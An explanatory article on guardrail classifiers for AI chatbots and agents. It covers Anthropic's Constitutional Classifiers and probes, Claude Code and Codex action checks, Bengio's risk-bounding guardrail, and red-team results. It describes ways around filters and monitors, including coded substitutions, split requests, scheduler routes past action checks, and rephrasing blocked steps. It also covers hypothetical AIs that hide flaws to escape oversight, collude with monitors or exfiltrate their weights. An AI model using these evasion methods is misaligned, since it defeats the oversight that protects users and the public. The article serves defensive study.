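# Guardrails that reject dangerous queries or answers as a defence against both misuse and loss of control

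## What does a guardrail do with a query, an answer or an action?

A guardrail is a check around an AI system that can stop a query, an answer or an action before it takes effect. A query is what a user sends in, an answer is the text the AI sends back, and an action is a step the AI takes with a tool, such as running a command on a computer. Companies that offer large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, run guardrails on them all the time, largely to keep the models from helping with crimes and weapons.

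Such checks are meant to prevent harm from both misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI to bring about, such as by asking a chatbot how to poison a neighbour. Loss of control is harm from an AI that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. The concern has grown with the spread of agents, AI systems that pursue a task through a series of actions instead of replying once and waiting. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with over 100 contributors, reserves the term "loss of control" for the extreme case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that wrecks one company's files is a far smaller failure of the same kind.

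Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs that review, has also proposed a guardrail with Cohen and other colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second AI that would double-check the actions an agent proposes, estimate the probability of various harms, and allow an action only if the risk was tolerable. Theguardrail is meant to address both misuse and loss of control.

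Most guardrails now in use rely on a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text or an action is to belong to a category, here "dangerous". The operator picks a threshold τ, and the guardrail blocks any text or action whose score s is at or above it (s ≥ τ) and lets the rest through.

Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless item that the guardrail blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous item that it lets through. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define the rates of these errors as conditional probabilities, which in plain notation come to:

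- false negative rate = P(let through | harmful)
- false positive rate = P(block | harmless)

Lowering τ makes misses rarer and wrong blocks more frequent. For a wrong block it is hard to beat the one in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In June 2026 its author asked Claude Fable 5, a new model from the company Anthropic, "What is protein?", and the safety filters passed the question to a weaker model. (Anthropic soon corrected this.)

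Some misses are accidental, and others are caused by an attacker. A jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer that the safeguards are meant to prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many dangerous queries. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to defeat a safeguard so that its owners can measure how well it resists attack and repair it.

### Learned refusals and separate checks

A guardrail is an external safeguard, a separate program placed between the user and the model or between the model and its tools. A chatbot can also refuse dangerous requests without one, because developers use demonstrations and human feedback to train models to refuse. That behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output, and changing it takes more training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters"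 and distinguish them from external ones, which monitor and control a system while it runs.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together in June 2026, are the clearest example of the difference between a model and its guardrails. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable, the version for the general public, came with classifiers that keep the main model from responding to requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic describes these classifiers as "separate AI systems". Mythos went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity checks lifted. Anthropic could therefore offer two levels of caution without training a second model.

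Developers can also change the filter without changing the model. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained the classifier on them. The number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also improved its cybersecurity classifier after an outside report of a way around it.

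The same independence makes a guardrail easy to remove. Anyone who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can use a setting that turns off all its requests for permission. People who download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, run it on their own machines without the developer's filters unless they choose to install them. The refusals a model has learned come with the weights, but users can train them away. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), retraining a model to misbehave removes the safeguards inside it, but controls on the platform outside it can persist. An external check can therefore survive tampering with the model, as long as the person tampering doesn't also run the platform.

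### Checking the query

A user who asks a chatbot how laboratories obtain and handle a toxic compound might be a pharmacology student or a poisoner. Legitimate science sometimes involves poisons. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers had to isolate toxic components of snake venom.

Suppose also that an engineer tells an agent to reduce the company's storage bill. The agent finds that backups take up most of the space and proposes to delete them.

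A check on the query runs before the main model responds, so it can't take the answer into account. On the Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check files, search results, stored memory and anything else the model reads, as well as what the user typed, so an attached document can trigger a block. The check usually has little information about who is asking, so a student and a poisoner who type the same words get the same score.

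If the chemistry question scores above the threshold, the system can refuse to answer, but Fable usually runs the request again on a less capable model (at present Claude Opus 5 for biology and chemistry), shows a notice, and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, which may trigger the filter again because the original question is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses so that they can reword the question or send it to the weaker model themselves. The rationale for switching is that the weaker model is less useful to someone planning an attack, while the student still gets an answer, if a poorer one. Anthropic blocks a few kinds of request outright, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

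The engineer's request should pass, because "Bring down the storage bill" is a harmless instruction and even a careful reading could not reveal a deletion that the agent has not yet thought of. Checking incoming text can still help protect the backups, because agents read files and web pages as they work, and an outsider can plant instructions there. According to InfoQ (2026), Claude Code inspects such material before adding it to the model's context, and includes a warning when the content looks malicious or tries to change the agent's instructions. This check could catch an order to erase the backups hidden in a shared document, but not a deletion that was the agent's own idea.

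### Checking the answer

Checking the answer can resolve much of the ambiguity that remains after checking the query, because the text the model wrote is now available. In response to the same question about the toxic compound, a model might describe the symptoms of exposure and the rules on storage, or it might set out a working procedure, which is more dangerous.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that output checks take more time and computation than input checks, because they depend on the model's output and have more data to process. Chatbots also normally display an answer as they write it. The operator can either hold the text back until the check has finished, which makes the user wait, or run the check alongside and cut off a failing answer after the user has already read part of it. Anthropic has some blocks that stop an answer midstream, and it charges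 for the text that came before the cut.

When a guardrail blocks an exchange, the operator can withhold the answer, remove the harmful part, or record the exchange and flag the account. Human review of each doubtful answer would often be better, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that decisions come too fast for that in chat applications with millions of users.

A guardrail does not check what happens to an answer afterwards, and it usually does not check the user's other conversations. A user can therefore split a dangerous task into pieces that each look innocent and ask for them separately. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests, but this finds them only after the answers have gone out.

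A text check does poorly in the backups example. Before it acts, the agent may write something like "I'll clear out redundant snapshots to free up space", which careful administrators routinely write too. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a widely used text classifier, checking a command that erases everything on a computer. The classification will vary with the surrounding words, because Llama Guard was built to moderate content and has no representation of the erasure being irreversible.

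### Checking the action

For an agent, a guardrail needs to check the actions themselves. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) says that what matters is whether the "executed action sequence satisfies explicit constraints". The check runs after the agent decides to use a tool and before the tool executes. It receives the command and its target, such as "delete" and the location of the backups.

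The oldest form of this check is human approval, as in Claude Code's cautious setting, where the user approves every command and every change to a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users tire of clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier handles most approvals. It reviews each step before it runs and, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, is meant to block steps that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives mass deletion of files as an example. The classifier also compares each step with the user's request. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes documentation stating that it blocks actions that "escalate beyond the task scope".

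The classifier should block the deletion of the backups simply because it can't be undone. But it may not have the facts needed to judge how much harm the deletion would do. The Decoder reports that Claude Code's classifier is given the conversation but deliberately not the tool results, in case they contain malicious content. It therefore has the engineer's request and the proposed deletion, but not the listing that would show whether a second copy exists elsewhere. Blocking is sensible without that information, though it will sometimes be a false positive.

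Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a comparable check, in which a separate reviewing agent judges actions that would leave the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex may work freely. The policy in OpenAI's *Auto-review* includes destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage among those to stop. But the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it, as OpenAI explains in an account of its own use of Codex. This exception is reasonable when the worry is loss of control, where an agent exceeds its orders. It is less reassuring against misuse, because if a resentful employee tells the agent to delete the backups, the deletion is exactly what the user requested, so the same command may need a different check for each danger.

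A check can be a fixed rule instead of a classifier. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how engineers at the company Nuro use a rule in their settings to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. Such a rule is predictable, but it ignores context, so it also blocks the rare deletion that someone wanted.

Each of these checks works only on actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) traced the routes by which an agent's decisions turn into effects on a computer and found that common placements miss several of them. For example, an agent might hand a job to the machine's scheduler, which carries it out later, after the check has finished. A monitor deep in the operating system catches nearly everything, but it does not record the content of what passes through it, so it is harder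 to tell a routine clean-up from the loss of the backups.

When the check blocks the deletion, by default the command does not run and the backups remain. Claude then looks for a safer way to proceed, perhaps by moving old copies to cheaper storage, or asks the engineer. Repeated blocks are a warning sign, since an agent that keeps rephrasing a forbidden step may eventually find a version that passes. The Decoder reports that Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. OpenAI stops the run automatically after repeated denials.

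Doing nothing is a good default when the action is a deletion, but stopping an action can sometimes do harm. If an agent is halfway through moving a database, with the old copy offline and the new one incomplete, stopping there can leave the company worse off than finishing. The operator has to work out beforehand what a safe stop would be in such a case.

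## Why expect one guardrail to serve against both dangers?

Before developers release a model, they test it by sending it dangerous requests and examining the responses. In his 2024 blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argued that passing such tests does not show that an AI is safe. A failed test reveals a problem the developer can work on, but a pass is less informative, because conditions in use may differ from test conditions and "attackers (or an out-of-control AI)" may try something the testers did not. An AI might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

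Bengio calls these tests spot checks, and they establish little. If a model gets through 10,000 test questions without one dangerous answer, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.03% (a standard statistical rule divides three by the number of tests). A service that handles a million questions a day could still give up to about 300 dangerous answers daily. The estimate holds only if users' questions resemble the test questions, and attackers look for ones that don't.

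Bengio proposes instead to judge the risk case by case while the system runs, and to reject any query or answer that might violate a safety specification, which states what the AI must not do. In this argument, a human attacker and a runaway AI pose the same problem because either can produce a case that nobody tested.

An earlier post by Bengio, *AI Scientists*, outlined the idea. It proposed using software to check each output before it takes effect, because people could not do this at the necessary scale. Bengio doubted that an ordinary capable model would be a safe checker, because training can leave it relying on one explanation of its data when others fit equally well. He wanted the checker to weigh all the plausible explanations and reject an action if the probability of major harm is above "a tiny but human-chosen threshold". The 2024 post also sought mathematical upper limits on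 that probability.

### Two dangers from an AI without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to Scientist AI, their proposed system that estimates how probable statements about the world are and has no goals of its own. They describe two ways in which such a system could still do harm, and so would need a guardrail.

A user could exploit an AI's knowledge to do harm, even if the AI itself has no bad intentions. They might ask it how to design a bioweapon or improve an explosive, or have it model how voters respond to different messages and then write propaganda based on the results.

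Someone could also turn a predictive AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. For example, a programmer automating a trading desk could write a program that queries the AI for the trade a profit-seeking agent would make next, places that trade, and repeats the process with the new prices added to the query. Each reply is only a prediction, but the loop as a whole pursues a goal and reacts to events. The dangers of goal-seeking AI could then return, including resistance to being switched off, since the system can't make a profit while it is off.

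Misuse can also lead to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues warn that bad actors might build an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes, and that humans could then lose control of it.

Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail on questions and answers to protect against both dangers. In the trading example, it would check each reply before the program could act on it. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get around it. They also say technical measures alone are not enough and call for legislation and treaties.

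### The three-step check

For each output, the guardrail does the following:

1. It works out the plausible readings of the safety rule, since rules in ordinary language are ambiguous.
2. It estimates the probability that the output violates at least one of those readings.
3. It rejects the output if that probability is above the threshold.

Let V₁, V₂, …, Vₖ be the events that the output violates readings 1 to k. The guardrail rejects the output when P(V₁ or V₂ or … or Vₖ) > τ.

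When the agent proposes to delete a company's backups, a rule against destroying valuable data can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the agent breaks the rule only if no other copy exists. On the broad reading, it breaks the rule by deleting any backup without an explicit order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a violation is 2% on the narrow reading and 60% on the broad one, and that the blocking threshold is 10%. The probability of violating at least one reading is at least 60%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. A guardrail that averaged the readings, with 90% of the weight on the narrow one, would get 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8% and allow it.

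This caution can make a guardrail reject almost everything if it considers enough far-fetched readings, because an extra reading can raise the estimated risk but never lower it. Bengio and colleagues want to count readings that are "sufficiently plausible", so whoever decides which readings qualify has as much influence on the result as whoever sets the threshold.

The guardrail also rejects questions with contradictory or nearly impossible premises. The probability of harm given a premise is P(harm and premise) / P(premise). If the premise has probability zero, the fraction is undefined, and the guardrail could return any number without being wrong. After a rejection, the system can still pass the task to a simpler AI with narrower limits or refer it to a person.

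Scientist AI is a research plan. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues propose adapting existing language models to check queries and answers, and accept that these models would be less reliable.

### What the argument assumes

The case for sharing one guardrail rests on four premises:

1. Both kinds of harm have to pass through the AI's outputs, meaning its answers and actions.
2. A guardrail can estimate the harm an output would do without knowing who or what intends it.
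3. It can make the estimate before the output takes effect.
4. No output can avoid the check.

**Harm passes through outputs.** Anthropic lists four reasons why its programming agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, make an honest mistake, follow instructions that an outsider planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. The defence in every case is to block the action, so it seems that checking outputs can guard against quite different dangers. However, the list doesn't include malicious users, so it only partly supports using one guardrail against both misuse and loss of control.

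Outputs can also cause harm that isn't visible in any one of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks. It describes a hypothetical programming AI that has learned to get its code accepted, whether or not the code is good. One of its many submissions contains a hidden flaw that later lets it release code without oversight. A guardrail that checked each submission separately could easily approve the flawed one.

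**Harm can be estimated without knowing the intention.** In a study of real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to grade how severe any harm was and, on a separate scale, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deciding whether to block is harder. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that, in most cases, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic also tested a version that received the agent's actions without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

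For answers, intention affects the probability of harm itself. Deleting the only backups destroys the same data whoever ordered it, but instructions for making a poison hurt nobody unless a reader uses them. The risk from one such answer is roughly

P(harm) ≈ P(the reader means harm) × P(a reader who means harm succeeds because of the answer).

If one reader in 10,000 wants to poison someone, and the answer would enable one in ten of those to succeed, each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a poisoning. Without information about the user, a guardrail's decision can only be based on an average like this. That average is enough to justify rejecting a request for a way to start a pandemic, since even a minute probability of one is too high, but it is a poor guide to whether to answer an ordinary chemistry question.

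Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is good evidence for Bengio's claim that the check has to be automatic, and it shows that software can judge a command in time when the danger is plain from the command itself.

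This evidence is weaker for harm that is hard to foresee. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that designs a new compound with destructive properties it did not predict. To stop this, a guardrail would need to understand the chemistry better than the AI did. They also expect routine monitors to be weaker than the systems they monitor, because checking everything with a top model would cost too much. They suggest passing doubtful cases up to stronger monitors. This approach is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the guardrail be at least as capable as the AI it guards, unless the weak monitor can reliably tell which cases are doubtful.

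The weakest premise is that **no output avoids the check**. Claude Code lets its agent read files, and edit them inside the user's project, without calling the classifier. Before auto mode became the default in August 2026, users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed. Stolen or published weights run without the developer's guardrail. Shah and colleagues also point out that if only one developer adds safeguards, attackers can switch to another developer's AI.

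A guardrail can fail even on outputs that it checks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to find where Anthropic's classifier failed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Bengio's 2024 post lists as unsolved the related problem of making sure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

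### How the threats differ

Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Misalignment includes an AI that actively escapes control, but an agent that deleted backups because it misunderstood what they were would count as a mistake. They divide these risks by who has the bad intent, because they think measures against bad people differ considerably from measures against bad AI.

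| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who tries to defeat the check? | A person, often from outside and sometimes with help | The AI itself, or nobody if the harm is accidental |
| Can they retry? | Yes, often cheaply, until the provider restricts or bans them | Yes, but a detected attempt can lead operators to investigate or shut down the AI |
| Is the output itself the harm? | Usually it is a step, because a person still has to act on it; propaganda is an exception | Often, because an action takes effect at once; it can also be a step in a longer plan |
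| What information does the check need? | Who is asking, for what purpose, and what they asked before | What the user authorised, and what the action would change |

The difference in retries changes how much an imperfect guardrail helps. Suppose it misses half of all dangerous outputs, independently each time. A user who tries five times gets at least one dangerous answer with probability 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%. An AI that needs five dangerous actions to carry out a plan gets all of them through with probability (½)⁵, or about 3%. Shah and colleagues reason similarly that a monitor colluding with the AI it is supposed to check must ignore bad behaviour reliably, because ignoring it half the time would probably still expose the AI. The guardrail's advantage against an AI disappears if one action is enough to cause a catastrophe, or if nobody responds to the alarms.

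The responses to misuse and loss of control also differ. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues suggest asking people who want access to dangerous capabilities to provide identification and state their purpose, then watching for abrupt changes in how they use the system. A company can also look at a user's past conversations, though this somewhat reduces privacy. An AI has no identification to check, but its developer can inspect its internal activity, which is impossible with a user. The developer can also have the AI propose an action several more times, and has more reason to investigate if every version looks suspicious.

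According to Shah and colleagues, examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on a specific input, whereas assessing misuse requires looking at the wider setting in which people use it. This is a strong argument against giving one classifier the same information for both jobs, but a weaker one against sharing the rest of the system. Shah and colleagues recommend restricted permissions, isolated computing environments and detailed logs both for a misaligned AI and for one that an outsider has hijacked. They also note that the threats can combine, as when a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company. In such cases they would combine defences against misuse and misalignment.

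Another reason to want a common check comes from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), who argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a user who wants something terrible. They think approaches without this trade-off are possible in principle, and recommend control methods and good governance alongside alignment.

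A guardrail can avoid the trade-off if it rejects harmful outputs even when the user asked for them. Codex's exception for authorised actions weakens that protection. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, is now meant never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user says, although the user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

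## How do deployed filters recognise dangerous queries and answers?

A guardrail that rejects harmful outputs even when the user asked for them needs a definition of harm that doesn't depend on the user. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic writes such a definition in ordinary language, uses its model Claude to turn it into training examples, and trains the filters on those examples. The filters deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published detailed tests of two versions, one from 2025 and one from 2026, so they are a good example of how a working filter tells dangerous exchanges from harmless ones.

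### From written rules to a classifier

The constitution is a list of principles defining which classes of content the filter should allow and which it should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a rule that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic builds the classifiers from this list as follows:

1. Claude writes a large number of queries and answers for every class of content, both allowed and forbidden.
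2. Anthropic varies these examples by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. It adds a fixed set of harmless queries written by a contractor, to reduce false positives.
4. It trains one classifier to score queries and another to score answers.

Claude writes each example to fit a known class, so the examples are already labelled. The allowed classes matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier whose only chemistry examples were about weapons might block all chemistry. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can amend the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

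Someone still has to decide the rules, and in some subjects no wording separates all the legitimate work from misuse. Anthropic's rules for its 2026 cybersecurity filters prohibit some techniques outright, such as evading a network's defences or copying data out of it, although the company acknowledges that defenders use them regularly. The rules place other techniques, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), in a category called high-risk dual use, where legitimate work differs from an attack only in its context, including who is doing it.

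### The 2025 results

Anthropic first tested a prototype filter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden queries, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found one, but a filter that blocked everything would also have passed this test. The prototype refused too many harmless queries and used a lot of computing power, so the result showed little about filters practical enough to deploy.

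Anthropic then built a more practical version of the classifiers and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

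In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack this system for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days, but four participants got through all eight questions in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier to break than a live service would be, because an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the recipe. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, which let participants keep refining their attacks against the same defences.

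### Judging the answer together with the query

Several of the successful attacks relied on codes and substitutions, such as writing "water" for the nerve agent soman. These worked because the 2025 version scored the query and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways to exploit this separation. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program and tell the model to assemble them, so that the whole question never appears in the query. An attacker can also tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer resembles cooking instructions when it is scored without the query that explains the code.

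These disguises also make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It got 74.2% right in normal conditions, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this kind. The researchers find the difference between the attacks concerning, because it suggests that someone could devise a disguise that reduces performance less.

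Their replacement is an exchange classifier. It first scores the query alone, then scores the answer alongside the query as the model writes, a batch of tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A substitution that would pass in the answer alone is easier to recognise next to the instruction that set it up.

Waiting for part of the answer before judging it can also prevent false positives. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) explains that a classifier that sees only the query must reject anything that could draw harm from any model, even if the model in use would have answered safely. Its method instead scores the unfinished answer at a few checkpoints, but an attacker who knows about them could get the model to open with a harmless preamble. Anthropic's exchange classifier runs throughout the answer, which makes this harder. However, it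 can still block on the query alone, so it avoids only some of these false positives.

The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities. It cost 50% more to run than the older pair because a larger model checked every answer.

### Spending computation on the doubtful cases

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed for filtering by arranging two classifiers in a cascade. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange. The second uses more and checks only the exchanges that the first one flags, before the system refuses anything. The first classifier can therefore have a low threshold and many false positives without annoying users.

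Its cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + p × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and p is the share of traffic that the cheap check passes on. In the first cascade the cheap classifier was about a third of the size and cost of the expensive one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking c₂ as 1, the cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, or less than half the cost of using the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for about 77% of what remains, because it runs on all the traffic. Together with newer models and better engineering, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

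The cascade still depends on its lightweight first classifier to recognise doubtful cases. Cunningham and colleagues set this classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming, but an unfamiliar kind of attack might score too low to reach the second check.

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for biology. Its 2025 system card for GPT-5 (the developer's safety report on the model), quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a fast classifier that decides only "whether or not the content is related to biology". If it is, the content goes to a second check that uses more compute. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising a weapon, but harmless biology content, such as a student's homework, also needs the second check. Anthropic's low-compute classifier screens for harmful exchanges from the start, so it can send fewer of them to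 a further check.

### Linear probes

Since most of the cascade's cost lay in the cheap check, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with something that costs almost nothing. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers in each of its layers, called activations. Normally it uses these to produce the next token and then discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. At token t this is

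p(harmful) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b).

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at that token, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The total inside the brackets, called the logit, is above zero when the probe's estimated probability of harm is above one half. Training sets only W and b and does not change the guarded model.

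In this plain form, the probe makes too many mistakes. A single odd word can produce a high score and stop a harmless answer, so Cunningham and colleagues average the logit over 16 consecutive tokens during training. In deployment, they use a running average instead, which takes less memory.

Another difficulty is that each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score an exchange that is still going on. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph about pesticides, and only one goes on to discuss making a nerve agent. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, since half the exchanges that begin that way are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score for harm is highest. The probe can then give the harmless opening of a harmful conversation a low score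 without penalty, but it is penalised heavily for a high score in a harmless conversation.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on a version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters (weights). A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many. On roughly 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. That was almost as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

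The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the final system uses both. The probe scores every exchange, and if its score is above a threshold, the separate classifier scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

If the probe gives a disguised request a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −1, the combined logit is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% probability of harm. The classifier alone would have rated the exchange as probably harmless.

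The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. With c₁ close to zero, the compute formula gives about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with the system would add roughly 1% more computation.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. Other research gives mixed support. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work. It caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in their test, whereas a language model checking the text caught 72.7%. They set both to flag at most 5% of harmless pieces, a much looser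 limit than Anthropic's.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), by contrast, covers 38 probes on 15 models. At the same false-alarm rate, probes that tracked harmfulness caught fewer harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did, and they failed when the prompt used persuasion. But those probes ran before the model began to reply. Alfano and colleagues' probe, like Anthropic's, scores every token, so it can also use evidence from the answer. Much of a probe's value may depend on having that evidence and on the amount of training data.

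### How well did the 2026 version resist attack?

Anthropic gave red-teamers eight target queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them, offering up to $35,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to more than five of the eight queries.

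Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The table compares it with the earlier designs, including Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 classifiers.

| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.073% |
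| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving in computation that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four designs. Relative to the 2025 design, the saving is about 29-fold.

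The improvement in refusals depends more on which earlier system it is measured against. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025, but their rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which it ran without blocking anything. Some of those queries may have been dangerous, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the filter would have wrongly blocked.

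The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the rates suggest, because its rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but if attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate of the two intermediate designs, that chance would be nearly 50%. The test therefore shows that the much cheaper final system was not obviously easier to break, but it can't show that adding the probe made the system more robust.

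No jailbreak of the final system succeeded on all eight queries, so the one rated a high-risk vulnerability must have succeeded on six or seven. Cunningham and colleagues mention a broader definition of a universal jailbreak, from Anthropic's 2025 research, which requires it to work consistently on a majority of the queries in a subject. This jailbreak might well meet that definition. The published rates also leave out jailbreaks that worked on five queries or fewer, though someone planning a particular attack may need only one of the eight answers.

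Results also depend on who the attackers are. Bounty hunters found no jailbreak that worked on all eight queries against either the earlier cascade of two classifiers or its successor. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's own 2025 standard requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of such weapons. For judging whether safeguards meet that standard, the experts' success against the earlier cascade is at least as informative as the bounty hunters' failure against its successor.

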